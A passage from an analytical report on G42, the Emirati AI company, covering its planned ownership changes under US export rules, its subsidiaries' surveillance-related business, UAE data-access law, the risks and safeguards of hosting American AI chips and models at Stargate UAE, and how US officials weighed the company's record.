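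This arrangement has some advantage for Washington. An independent chairman could promise that G42 would refuse requests from the spy agencies, but he could not stop the agencies from making them. Sheikh Tahnoon may be able to do both. But the promise then depends on one man's word, and few people inside G42 would be in a position to notice, let alone report, that he had broken it.

His other investments give him some reason to keep it. He heads Judan, a financial holding company worth $237 billion. In March 2026 Judan agreed to buy 50.1% of Alpha Wave Global, a Miami firm that has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s Judan buys major stake in US AI investor* (2026). A leak of an American company's model from an Emirati data centre would therefore hurt businesses he has an indirect stake in, although that stake may be too small to matter much compared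 with a national security objective.

### The plan to make G42 an American company

G42's ownership may soon change because of a deadline in US export rules. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses chip exports, allowed G42 and Core42 to receive advanced chips without a licence for each sale. That permission expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. To keep their approval, the two companies must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again, according to the explanation published with the rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

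BIS did not define "US company". In *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*, the law firm Morrison Foerster takes the term to mean a company headquartered in the United States. If that is right, G42 could meet the condition by moving its head office there and keeping the same owners.

Over the summer, the press reported increasingly ambitious plans at G42. In mid-July the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). Bloomberg reported at the start of September that G42 was in exploratory talks with potential investors about raising billions of dollars, and on September 4 that executives had discussed selling a majority stake to American companies.

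According to TNW, the options in that last report included an American majority shareholder and a new company set up in the United States. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that nobody had made a final decision. A G42 representative told Bloomberg that the company was focused on its long-term growth strategy and did not comment on confidential discussions.

The plan may have grown from selling "some shares" to selling a majority, or different people may just have described different options to different reporters. G42 also needs a lot of money for its five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, so a share sale could be partly meant to help pay for it.

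The options would have very different effects on who controls the company:

| Change | What it would alter | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of a minority stake to Americans | Possibly more American directors | Sheikh Tahnoon's control |
| US headquarters or parent company, same owners | US courts and regulators could reach the parent's executives and records more easily | The people who appoint the board |
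| American majority shareholder | The buyer could normally replace the chairman and chief executive | Data centres and staff in the UAE, and Emirati law over both |

The third option also needs a closer look, because an American buyer may not be independent of Abu Dhabi. Alpha Wave is based in Miami, but Sheikh Tahnoon's company will control it once Judan completes its purchase. No report names Alpha Wave as a possible buyer of G42, though its case shows that an "American majority shareholder" could be a company Sheikh Tahnoon controls. BIS would have to check who appoints the immediate buyer's directors.

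The rule extends nothing automatically to G42 if it becomes American. BIS would still have to give notice or list it again, and could later change the list. TNW therefore overstates the rule's permanence when it argues that American ownership appeals to G42 because it is the only structure that does not need renewing. On the other hand, missing the deadline might not hurt G42 much, because the Commerce Secretary could approve it as it is. The Secretary has 30 days to decide on a request for approval, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

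The July list covers G42, its G42 Cloud Technology unit and Core42, but not Presight, CPX or AstraTech. A separate list is for American AI companies, and BIS's approval of those companies extends to their subsidiaries. If G42 moved onto that list, its data-analysis and cybersecurity companies might also gain the right to buy advanced chips. BIS could prevent this by excluding them, or G42 could sell its cloud business to Americans and leave the others under Emirati ownership.

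Presight and CPX may not need their own chips, since they could rent computing power from Core42. The regulations do not stop even a foreign customer from renting it remotely, as Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) points out. The UAE government can also buy chips without G42, because BIS approved its agencies separately, with no nationality condition or expiry date. BIS named the armed forces and the defence ministry as examples, and the wording seems broad enough to include the Signals Intelligence Agency.

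### Presight: data analysis for governments

Presight is the G42 company whose work most resembles that of Pegasus, the DarkMatter data unit that Xiao once ran. It sells a data-analysis system called TAQ to governments and businesses. Zhou Xiaodong, its technology chief in late 2023, came from Pegasus. But G42 set up Presight in 2020, and the similar work and Zhou's background do not show that Presight took over Pegasus's contracts or data.

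Presight joined Abu Dhabi's stock exchange in March 2023 after selling about $496 million of shares. It is easier to study than most of the group because a listed company must publish accounts and disclose important deals. Those filings are good evidence of who pays Presight and roughly what for, but much weaker evidence of which records a police force loads into the software or whom the force searches for.

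In February 2025, Presight announced a six-year, $190 million contract with the city government of Astana, the capital of Kazakhstan. The project covers traffic management, public safety and public services, which are ordinary things for a city to buy. But a system that can find a stolen car by its number plate can also list the cars parked near a protest. Whether it is used that way depends on who may run a search, whether the system records each search, and whether anyone outside the police checks those records. Kazakhstan has prosecuted protesters and opposition activists, so these controls matter more there than they would in a country with stronger courts.

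The contract is a reason to ask about safeguards, but no public evidence shows that Astana's authorities, or any other customer, have used Presight's software to track a critic.

Much of Presight's business has nothing to do with policing. In 2024 it acquired 51% of AIQ, which develops AI for the energy industry. The Emirati state oil company ADNOC kept the other 49% and received 4% of Presight, according to Journal of Petroleum Technology's *ADNOC and G42 Bring Presight into AI Venture AIQ*. The following year AIQ announced a $340 million contract with ADNOC, considerably larger than the one in Astana. ADNOC is now both a part-owner of Presight and a major customer of its group.

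### CPX: cybersecurity

CPX does defensive work, protecting the networks of government bodies, businesses and operators of critical infrastructure. The UAE has good reason to pay for this, particularly since the war with Iran. CPX may have inherited something from DarkMatter, but this remains unproved.

Defending a network requires extensive access to it. Security staff collect records of who logged in and which machines communicated, and may inspect the traffic itself. They often hold administrator passwords too. Someone with that access could read a client's files, or copy them for a government agency, without an exploit like the one DarkMatter bought for Karma. The same risk exists with every company that runs security for others, including American ones, and clients rely on contracts and audits to limit it.

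CPX is different because of the history around it, since DarkMatter also called its work entirely defensive. But DarkMatter's record doesn't show what CPX has done. There is no documented case of CPX hacking anyone or giving a client's data to the UAE's intelligence services, though unlike Presight it has no stock exchange listing of its own under which it would have to publish much about its contracts.

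### AstraTech: Botim's calls and payments

In December 2022 G42 led a $500 million investment in AstraTech, a Dubai technology company that later acquired Botim. AstraTech wanted to build an "ultra platform" that combined messages and calls with shopping and financial services. Giacomo Ziani had similar plans for ToTok. G42 now lists AstraTech among its companies.

Botim and ToTok are separate apps, so Patrick Wardle's tests of ToTok are not evidence about Botim. There is no public proof that Botim passes its users' conversations to the government.

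As with ToTok, though, Botim's operator can probably see who contacts whom, and an app that also handles money can link those contacts to payments. Many foreign workers in the UAE use such apps to call their families and send wages home, so one company could hold an unusually full record of a person's private life. The UAE decides which internet-calling services may operate, so it has leverage over Botim whoever owns it.

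### What UAE law lets the state demand

The Emirati constitution protects the secrecy of communications, but only "in accordance with the law", which gives the authorities wide powers. Prosecutors can seize messages and have calls recorded for a criminal investigation with the attorney general's approval, and they do not need an independent judge to agree. The crimes they may investigate include many kinds of speech. The 2021 law on rumours and cybercrime, for instance, makes it an offence to publish false news or material that harms the reputation of the state.

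The security services have their own powers. Human rights groups have complained for years that the government does not publish the law governing the State Security Agency, the domestic intelligence service. A company that receives an order under an unpublished law is unlikely to be able to tell whether the order is valid, and its customers cannot tell either.

The UAE's federal data-protection law exempts government bodies and data held by security and judicial authorities. It also exempts companies in free zones that have their own privacy laws, such as Abu Dhabi Global Market, where ToTok's companies were registered. That zone has a data-protection commissioner and courts that apply English common law, often with foreign judges. These are useful protections in a dispute between a customer and a company. But federal criminal law applies in the zone, so a company cannot refuse a prosecutor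 on the grounds that it is registered there.

The government's informal power over G42 may matter more than its formal powers. A phone call from an official could be enough to make the company comply, because it needs government licences and contracts, its chairman is the national security adviser, and most of its staff need a visa to stay in the country. The request would not need a statute to authorise it, and there would be no order to challenge.

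### Courts, press and outside critics

Somebody who suspected that the state had taken their data from a G42 company would struggle to prove it in an Emirati court. Gabriela Knaul, then the UN's expert on the independence of judges, visited the country in 2014 and concluded that the executive controlled the judiciary in practice. Critics also risk long prison terms. Ahmed Mansoor was already serving ten years when a court added another 15 in a mass trial in 2024. Loujain Alhathloul sued DarkMatter in Oregon rather than in the UAE.

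The local press is not much of a check either. Al Bayan belongs to Dubai Media, a government company. In a July article on the possible share sale, it wrote that the export decision let G42 buy chips freely for at least nine months, but nine months is the limit unless BIS extends it. The article also omitted the requirement that G42 become a US company, which is the most obvious reason for it to want American shareholders. In September Al Bayan wrote that G42 no longer needed an American licence, without mentioning the deadline. Il Foglio, an Italian newspaper, had reported both the deadline and the requirement within a week of the decision. The omissions may be due to carelessness rather than censorship, but reporters in the UAE have strong reasons to avoid embarrassing a company that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs.

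Most of the scrutiny G42 receives therefore comes from abroad. Jonny Gannon, a CIA officer, investigated the company's leadership, partners and security practices, according to The Jerusalem Post. Emirati officials also learned through him what the US government wanted changed. Such pressure evidently works, since G42 replaced its Chinese equipment. But the American demands were mainly about keeping technology from China, so G42 could meet all of them and still hand a dissident's messages to the UAE government.

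G42 presents itself as promoting high standards in AI. In February 2025, it launched the Responsible AI Foundation with Microsoft to encourage good practice in the Middle East and developing countries. A year later, it signed an agreement with Credo AI, an American company that sells software to check whether AI systems follow rules and policies. These commitments may well improve how G42 builds and tests its models, but they have less bearing on how its staff would respond to a secret order for a customer's data.

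Human Rights Watch has accused the Emirati authorities of using advanced technology to monitor public spaces, internet activity and people's phones on a huge scale. Presight and CPX both serve the Emirati government, but the accusation is against the state and is not proof against either company.

G42 could answer some of this criticism by publishing how many government demands for data its companies receive and how often they refuse, as Microsoft does for its own services. Emirati secrecy rules might prevent it from counting the intelligence agencies' requests, and the figures would probably leave out informal requests made by telephone. Even an incomplete count would let outsiders see whether a G42 company had ever refused a government demand.

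## What a data-centre host could do and which safeguards limit it

American companies that trust G42 as a host take on four risks. G42 could read its customers' data. G42 or the UAE government could copy an American company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Chips, or remote access to them, could reach someone the US government has not approved, which is known as diversion. The UAE could also use lawfully bought computing power for its own surveillance.

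### Four different risks

A host that read its customers' data would mainly harm the people described in it, who might never find out. This is the risk closest to the ToTok allegations. Some of the data is very sensitive. M42, G42's healthcare company, had collected about 700,000 DNA samples by late 2024, according to the CSIS study *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*.

If somebody copied a model's weights, the developer would lose the most. Copying would leave the original file in place, so the theft could go unnoticed. The thief could run the model without the developer's filters or account bans. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping its best models out of Abu Dhabi, but OpenAI has not made clear which of its models will run there.

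Washington has worried most about diversion to China. As CSIS points out, people can use chips remotely, so a banned company could rent computing power through a front company without any chip leaving the data centre.

State surveillance, by contrast, would not require anyone to steal anything or break an export rule. A police force could pay for access to a model and use it to translate, search and summarise messages it had already collected. A language model could go further than the software DarkMatter's Pegasus unit sold by processing messages that analysts had no time to read.

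G42 has a strong interest in preventing the diversion of American chips, because a single proven case could end its supply. It has less to lose by helping the UAE government watch its critics, an issue American officials have emphasized much less.

### Who does what at Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a planned computing cluster in Abu Dhabi with a capacity of one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. It is the first part of a five-gigawatt campus. When the partners announced it in May 2025, they expected the first 200 megawatts to go live in 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*.

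G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to the partners' joint press release, *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (SoftBank, 2025). IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* reported that G42 also pays for the buildings. G42's subsidiary Khazna is developing the site, Nvidia supplies the chips, and Cisco supplies the network security.

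Ownership of the chips is less certain. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centres, lists G42 as the likely owner and OpenAI as the user, but notes that Oracle may be able to buy chips for the site too. The partners have not published the lease, so it is also unclear whether OpenAI rents from G42 directly or through Oracle.

On this evidence, G42 is the landlord and probably owns the equipment, while American companies hold the administrator accounts. This arrangement should keep G42's staff from accessing users' data or the model weights. But as landlord, G42 controls physical access to the site and its power supply, and the roles could change when a contract ends.

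OpenAI may not be the campus's only tenant. The computing power is for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Google. G42 was in advanced talks with both, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). The "approved" providers could include G42's own cloud company, Core42.

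There is no public confirmation that any of Stargate UAE was running by December 5, 2026. UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch* gave an earlier target of the third quarter. By June the target had moved to the end of the year, and in late October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described the site as expected to open. On November 23 Epoch AI listed the site as under construction, with no computing power in use. It projected that the first two buildings would be operating by December 1, but its latest satellite image was a year old.

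G42 already hosts American chips outside Stargate, so the risks do not depend on Stargate opening. The CSIS group toured a 21-megawatt data centre that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft, and the companies were planning three larger ones. In September 2025 the US government approved licences for Microsoft to send more than 60,000 Nvidia chips to the UAE under "stringent" safeguards, according to Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* reported that those licences nearly tripled Microsoft's computing power there.

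The war with Iran may make the later stages of the campus harder to inspect. Officials now expect to spread the rest of it across the country, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). An auditor would then have more entrances and staff to check. Officials are also considering putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains, which suggests that the armed forces may be among the customers. G42 told Reuters that work was going as planned.

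### One question, three ways of hosting it

Suppose a woman in Dubai asks an American chatbot hosted in Abu Dhabi whether she could go to prison for sharing a post that criticises the police. Anyone who has hacked her phone, as DarkMatter's team hacked others with Karma, can read the question as she types it, whichever data centre runs the model.

The phone encrypts the question before sending it, so her telecoms company can see that she is using the chatbot, and when, but can't read the words. The server has to decrypt the question because the model needs readable text. The answer travels back encrypted. The provider may keep a copy of the question and answer, linked to her account. This copy probably matters most, because an official could ask for it months later.

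Who can read the question on the server depends on who runs it.

| Who | A US cloud company runs the servers | Core42 runs the servers | G42 runs its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building staff | Chip activity and traffic volumes | The same | The same |
| Server operator | The US company can read the text, unless it uses protected processors | Core42 may be able to, depending on who holds the keys | G42 can read it |
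| Model's developer | Usually can read it | Depends on the contract | G42 is the developer |
| UAE government | Can demand it from the US company's local business | Can demand it from Core42, or may receive it as the customer | Can demand it from G42 |
| US government | Can demand it under US law | May get only encrypted text | Has little direct reach |

When a US cloud company runs the servers, the UAE has to demand data from a business that has lawyers and a reputation abroad to protect. The company might still comply, since it has staff and a licence in the country. Microsoft's *Azure for secure worldwide public sector cloud adoption* explains that customers can choose the region for most of its cloud services, but that choice doesn't solve the problem. Data kept in the UAE is easier for the UAE to reach.

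According to G42, Core42's cloud for the Abu Dhabi government runs on Microsoft's Azure platform, with a control system called Insight on top. If the woman put her question to a government chatbot on that cloud, the agency running the chatbot would receive it without any breach of security, because the agency is the cloud's customer.

G42 executives told the CSIS group that foreign governments could obtain data from the Core42 system but not read it. They had in mind laws such as the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. So the encryption that Core42 advertises protects Emirati data from the US government. Whether it also protects residents from the UAE government depends on who holds the keys, which is not clear from the executives' account.

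G42 also has its own models, such as Jais, which works in Arabic and English. If the woman used a chatbot that G42 built and ran on one of these models, no American company would see her question or be able to object to a demand for it. There is no public evidence that G42 has handed over a chatbot user's questions, but an outsider would have no obvious way to find out.

### Encryption and protected processors

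Ordinary encryption protects data in transit and in storage. Confidential computing uses protected processors to extend that protection to data in use. The processor keeps the contents of its memory encrypted and decrypts them only inside the chip, so a host's administrator who looked at the memory would see only scrambled data. The processor also produces a signed statement of the software it is running, which a customer's computer can check before it sends anything.

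This could protect the woman's question and the model weights, since both must be in memory when the model answers. But it does not help if the approved software is designed to save every question. The customer also has to trust the chip's maker.

The host's physical access is a more serious problem. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat protections built into Intel and AMD processors. Both companies regard physical attacks as outside the scope of these protections. A data-centre host has more physical access than almost anyone, so a customer relying on these processors also needs guarded rooms and staff it trusts.

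G42 has taken sensible precautions against outsiders. According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), its data centres keep the computing network physically separate from the cameras and cooling systems, so a hacker who broke into the cooling system could not reach the servers from there. They also use encryption that meets FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for checking that encryption products work properly. Meeting that standard does not show whether the person holding the key would obey a government order.

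### Staff, customers and the location of chips

Having Americans run the servers is probably the best protection for data and weights at Stargate UAE. OpenAI and Oracle can decide who gets administrator passwords, keep the encryption keys, and shut the system down if something looks wrong. They can do much of this from the United States, out of reach of Emirati officials.

A data centre can't be run entirely remotely. Someone in Abu Dhabi has to replace broken machines, and that person needs a visa and has to obey Emirati law. Semafor reported that G42 does not allow Chinese nationals to work at its data centres and screens everyone else. That reduces the risk of a Chinese agent, but it doesn't address pressure on an employee from the UAE's security services.

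To keep banned companies from renting the chips, the host or cloud company checks who a customer is, who owns it and what it plans to do. The US and UAE governments promised to strengthen these checks when they announced the campus. But a front company can have documents that raise no concerns, and an approved customer can resell its access. Identity checks also would not stop an Emirati ministry, which would pass them under its own name.

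Monitoring can catch some of what the paperwork misses. Semafor described equipment that lets G42 watch computing levels for signs that a customer is building a model large enough to raise national security concerns. This helps detect a hidden Chinese customer training a large model, which takes a great deal of computing power. But searching a few thousand dissidents' messages would take so little that it would probably look like ordinary office work.

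Location tracking addresses the simplest kind of diversion, in which someone removes the chips. In one method, a chip answers a signal from computers at known locations. Because signals have a maximum speed, a quick reply proves that the chip is not far away. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan US bill, would require tracking for certain chips. In the law-journal note *Chip Wall*, Shao (2026) criticises the proposal but allows that it may be well-intentioned.

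Even perfect tracking would show only where a chip is. A chip in Abu Dhabi would appear at the correct address even if a Chinese company were secretly renting it or a police force were using it to search private messages.

### G42's own compliance system

In its February 2026 announcement, G42 described its Regulated Technology Environment, which it calls a "gold standard", as a secure computing framework that it had developed under the guidance of the US and UAE governments. The system restricts entry to the buildings and access to the software, screens staff, logs activity, and separates regulated work from other work.

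G42 gave the CSIS group documents listing its controls, which included inspections, record-keeping and a duty to tell US officials about breaches of licence terms. G42 also had stricter checks for customers who train the most advanced models. It had voluntarily adopted more than 100 controls from a catalogue published by the US standards agency, NIST, but the catalogue has over 1,000 entries, so the number alone proves little. The group thought many of the measures were standard for commercial data centres and that it could not judge their quality without more technical detail.

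The controls seem to cost G42 some business. One of its executives complained to the group that compliance had made its prices too high and driven customers to less careful rivals. The executive also wanted Washington to impose the same rules on companies everywhere, so the complaint was partly lobbying.

In the February announcement G42 also said it intended to build a "common operating picture", a continuous record of where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. It planned to track computing use with cryptography, down to the level of "tokens". In AI a token is usually a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, but the announcement does not define the word. Jacob Helberg, a senior US State Department official, said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to the news site Circuit.

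It is hard to tell how much of this exists. AI Spectrum India's *G42 receives U.S. approval for advanced AI chip exports* carries a November 2025 statement in which G42 referred to a common operating picture "developed through close U.S.–UAE collaboration". Three months later, G42 announced that it intended to build one. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the State Department described the Regulated Technology Environment as "already operational", but the common operating picture as something G42 and its partners were still exploring. The November statement may have used the phrase loosely. In any case, the environment should count for more as a safeguard than the common operating picture, a tracking system that was still a plan.

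Tracking could also create a privacy risk. A detailed record of each customer's computing use would help G42 catch banned users, but would also give it more information about legitimate customers. The safest design would count usage without recording what anyone asked. G42 has not explained which design it will choose.

Core42 signed an agreement in 2026 to develop cybersecurity with the Technology Innovation Institute, according to Telecompaper's *Core42 and TII partner on sovereign cloud and AI security* (2026). The institute belongs to an Abu Dhabi government research council, whose secretary-general in October 2024 was Faisal Al Bannai, the founder of DarkMatter. No public evidence suggests that the institute can see Core42's customers' data, but a customer who wanted protection from the Emirati state would have reason to ask which parts of the system came from the institute.

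### Audits and the Microsoft agreement

Microsoft announced an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement alongside its $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024. Despite its name, the agreement is a contract between the two companies. Microsoft (2024) described it as binding and said the companies developed it in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. It covers cybersecurity, data protection, export controls and responsible AI, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed reviews Microsoft's plans*.

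Microsoft's deal with G42 reportedly forbids G42 to use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and requires Microsoft's permission before G42 shares the technology with other governments or militaries. CSIS took these terms from press reporting in September 2024. If the reporting is accurate, they are among the few safeguards that directly address the surveillance people fear because of DarkMatter's record.

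How far the agreement limits G42 depends on wording that the companies have not published. It is unclear, for example, whether the public-safety software that Presight sells to cities would count as surveillance, or whether "other governments" includes the UAE's own agencies. The agreement covers Microsoft's technology, so OpenAI and Oracle would need similar terms of their own at Stargate UAE.

Enforcement is another weak point. The US and UAE governments both support and oversee the agreement, according to Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024). This makes sense for export controls, since both want American chips to keep arriving, but much less for surveillance, because the UAE government would be overseeing a limit on help with its own spying. Enforcing that limit would therefore fall to Washington and Microsoft. Microsoft could withdraw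 its services, but it owns shares in G42 and plans to invest $15.2 billion in the UAE by the end of the decade.

Audits are supposed to show whether these promises are kept. US Defense Department contractors reportedly check the G42 data centres that Microsoft operates, looking for weaknesses that China could exploit. This is a serious test, and more than most commercial customers get. But a contractor looking for Chinese break-ins would have no particular reason to examine what an Emirati agency with a valid account was doing.

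On their short visit, the CSIS researchers found nothing that contradicted G42's claims and thought its controls plausible and in line with industry practice, but they could not fully verify them. The UAE government paid some of the delegation's travel costs but did not fund the study or have any input into its content. The researchers also doubted that commercial standards were enough anywhere, citing research by RAND, an American think tank, which found that protecting model weights from a determined state would take much stronger security than AI companies and cloud providers had, whether in the United States or the UAE.

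### Usage policies

American AI companies also set rules on what customers may do with their models. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies barred police from using its services for live facial recognition in public places, and barred customers from scoring people on their social behaviour. Uses for national security or intelligence needed OpenAI's approval, so the company could decide whether to accept an Emirati intelligence agency as a customer.

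A provider that runs its own model can enforce such rules directly by scanning questions automatically, having staff review suspicious ones, and closing accounts. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring social media, apparently for Chinese security services.

That case was relatively easy to spot because the users discussed the tool. A request to summarise a thousand Arabic messages is much more ambiguous, because the messages could be complaints to a housing office or private chats taken from activists' phones, and the text may not show how the agency got them. Some large customers also negotiate terms under which the provider does not keep their requests, so it has less to review.

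A provider will sometimes act against a friendly government. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Microsoft said it reviewed its own business records and the newspaper's reporting, but not the customer's content. Enforcement therefore began with journalists and their sources, and a similar leak is less likely in the UAE, where sources would risk long prison terms.

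Core42's encryption could make enforcement even harder. If it does keep foreign governments from reading Emirati data, it may also keep Microsoft from seeing that a customer has broken the rules. An American provider's usage policy would not apply to a model that G42 developed itself, although Microsoft's contract might if the model ran on Microsoft's cloud.

A provider might also be reluctant to enforce its rules against such an important client. OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi in November 2026, for uses including government permits and investments by Mubadala, the state fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the finished Stargate cluster could connect every UAE government agency to the most advanced models. Most of this work will probably be routine, but suspending one agency for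 misuse could put the rest of the provider's business there at risk.

### How well the safeguards match the risks

Critics of such deals could reasonably argue that most of the safeguards address diversion and theft, while few address surveillance by an approved customer. To test this claim, the table shows which risks each safeguard addresses.

| Safeguard | Host reads data | Someone copies weights | Chips are diverted | Approved customer spies |
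|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption and protected processors | Strong, but weaker against physical access | Strong, but weaker against physical access | Little effect | None, and may hide it |
| US staff in control | Helps a lot | Helps a lot | Helps | Helps only if they can see the use and object |
| Customer checks | Little effect | Little effect | Help, except against good front companies | Little effect |
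| Chip location tracking | None | None | Stops removal, not remote use | None |
| Audits | Help | Help | Help | Little effect unless auditors examine use |
| Microsoft agreement | Covers data protection | Covers cybersecurity | Covers export controls | Reportedly bans it for G42 |
| Usage policies | None | None | Help if the provider blocks banned users | Ban some of it, but are hard to enforce |

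The claim is largely right. Only the Microsoft agreement and the usage policies have rules against surveillance, and both rely on an American company to discover a breach and then punish a major business partner. More safeguards address diversion than any other risk, and some address only diversion, in line with what the US government asked for.

Encryption and American control of the servers would help protect customers' data at Stargate UAE, making it considerably harder for G42 to do there what US officials accused ToTok's operators of doing. Export licences may also contain unpublished conditions on surveillance.

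American companies could strengthen the safeguards by writing surveillance limits into their contracts with Emirati agencies, naming the agencies that may not use a model, and reserving the right to examine how the others use it. The UAE would probably resist such examinations. It is paying for a sovereign cloud so that foreigners cannot read its government's data, and an American company would have to read some of that data to check for misuse.

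## How Washington and US companies have weighed the record

US officials and companies have made six major decisions about G42 since 2023, and China was the main issue in most of them. DarkMatter gave some officials a reason to distrust Peng Xiao. None of the conditions Washington has made public deals with spying on dissidents or app users.

| Date | Decision | Part played by the surveillance record |
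|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The Biden administration presses G42 to leave its Chinese partners instead of blacklisting it | Some: Xiao's past at DarkMatter added to officials' distrust |
| April 2024 | Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in G42 | Probably some: the contract reportedly bans surveillance |
| March 2025 | The US panel that reviews foreign investments clears G42's stake in Cerebras, an American chipmaker | None known |
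| May 2025 | The US and the UAE agree a framework for up to 500,000 chips a year | None known |
| November 2025 | The Commerce Department authorises chips for G42 itself | None known |
| July 2026 | BIS lets G42 and Core42 receive advanced chips without individual licences | None in the published rule |

Officials may have discussed DarkMatter or ToTok in private, so "none known" means only that there is no public sign of it.

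The concern about China is that G42 could pass American technology to Beijing. Fortune (2023) reported that Huawei, which is under US sanctions, supplied G42's computing infrastructure. G42 also worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI during the pandemic. Senate Banking Democrats cite a Financial Times report that Biden-era intelligence officials believed technology from G42 had helped China upgrade its missiles. G42 has since removed Huawei's equipment and promised to sell its Chinese holdings, though another Abu Dhabi firm, Lunate, took over its China fund.

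### The demands of 2023

US officials discussed putting G42 on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist that cuts companies off from American technology. They decided to try persuasion first, according to Nasha Niva's *How the CIA decided*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. In spring 2023 Alan Estevez, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Sheikh Tahnoon that the Emirates had to choose between American and Chinese technology.

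The sheikh visited the United States that June and received a list of demands, including an independent audit to confirm that G42 had broken with its Chinese partners. He agreed to the audit. Estevez later returned to Abu Dhabi and concluded that G42 was keeping its word. Others in the administration were less sure, so the White House asked the CIA for its own assessment.

The US government also controlled access to Nvidia's best chips, which G42 badly wanted. In late 2023 it tightened its export rules, effectively stopping those chips from reaching the UAE, according to *Trump's AI thaw*, an article from the European foreign-policy think tank ECFR.

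American officials could have used that leverage to ask what happened to ToTok's data, or whether former DarkMatter staff at G42 still worked with the intelligence services. There is no report that they asked either question.

### Jonny Gannon's mission

According to a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report, CIA director William Burns sent Jonny Gannon to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to head the agency's station under cover of a job at the US embassy. Gannon had been at the CIA for more than two decades and was in a senior post in Washington at the time. Burns introduced him to Sheikh Tahnoon as one of the Americans working to free the hostages held by Hamas. Gannon and Tahnoon got on well, partly because they shared an interest in Brazilian jiu-jitsu.

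Gannon examined G42's leadership, technology partners and security practices, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*. He focused on Xiao and the company's past connections with Chinese technology and surveillance businesses. NDTV reported that he was also there to judge whether Sheikh Tahnoon could be trusted with advanced American AI, and it lists Xiao's links to DarkMatter among the reasons G42 was under scrutiny. The surveillance record therefore helped prompt the investigation, but the problems Gannon reportedly raised with the Emiratis were about China.

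For more than six months, Gannon told the sheikh what G42 needed to do to get American technology. Xiao promised that Americans could visit G42's data centres and talk to its employees. When US intelligence found facts that contradicted Xiao's promises, Gannon quietly told Xiao or the Emirati authorities, and the problems soon disappeared. G42 said it had removed Huawei equipment worth $150 million. Gannon then flew home to brief Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Brett McGurk, the White House's Middle East coordinator.

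It is unclear why the problems disappeared. G42 may have fixed whatever Gannon pointed out, as Washington wanted, or it may have learned what American spies could see and hidden it better. Finding out would take an inspection by someone who had not given G42 the hints.

The main conflict critics see in Gannon's two roles is that he was judging work he had helped G42 do. An assessor has to be willing to fail a company, which is harder for an adviser who wants it to pass. *Deep diplomacy* (Gamie, 2026), an article very critical of Emirati influence in Washington, reports that some officials thought he had "identified with the other side".

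The White House shares the responsibility. Nasha Niva reports that National Security Council officials who favoured working with the UAE distrusted the CIA's analysts, so they called Gannon for his personal opinion. They also gave him messages to take to the sheikh. Gannon was therefore doing what at least some of his superiors wanted, but he was poorly placed to give them a detached view.

In June 2024 Xiao flew to Washington with Sheikh Tahnoon. At the sheikh's estate in McLean, Virginia, he gave American officials a presentation on the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and warned that the United States could soon lose its lead in AI if it did not work with G42. The officials argued about this in front of their hosts. Seven months later DeepSeek released a model that shocked Silicon Valley. The release made Xiao look right about China's abilities, but it did not show that G42 could have helped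 the United States stay ahead.

Gannon retired from the CIA in the summer of 2025. His biography at the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, describes him as an adviser in private intelligence and a member of the US-UAE Business Council. According to Gamie, he now arranges meetings between American executives and Emirati security officials and has tried to win G42 as a client. McGurk became an adviser to Cisco, one of the companies in Stargate UAE.

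No public evidence shows that Gannon expected such work while he was assessing G42, or that it affected his advice. But he now has a financial interest in good relations with people he once investigated, so his current statements about G42 deserve less weight than what he reported at the time.

### Microsoft and the other companies

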